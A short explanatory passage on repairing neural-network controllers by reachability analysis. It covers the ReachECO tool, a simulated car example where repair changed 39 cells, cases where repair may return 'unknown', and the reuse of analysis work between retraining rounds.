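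When the property concerns later failures, even an exact patch needs another check, because the new action may take the system to states it has never reached before, where the controller could fail. Two corrections can also require different actions in the same cell.

A repair may change more than it needs to if the analysis is too cautious. In another test by Kresse and colleagues, a simulated car avoided every obstacle in 1,000 runs, but the analysis found a possible collision after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells and proved the new controller safe. The car almost never visited some of those cells in simulation. Those rarely visited cells may contain rare failures that the runs missed, or the analysis may have included states the car cannot reach.

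Repeated retraining and checking may never produce a safe network. ReachECO always stops under stated assumptions, but it may return "unknown" instead of a repaired controller.

Some work from one check can be reused in the next. Teuber and colleagues analyze the physical system only once and reuse the resulting formulas after each round of training. An engineer can also save one unsafe input from each old region and run the new network on those inputs first. This takes less than a second for a small network and can show that a repair has failed before the program starts another run of several hours.
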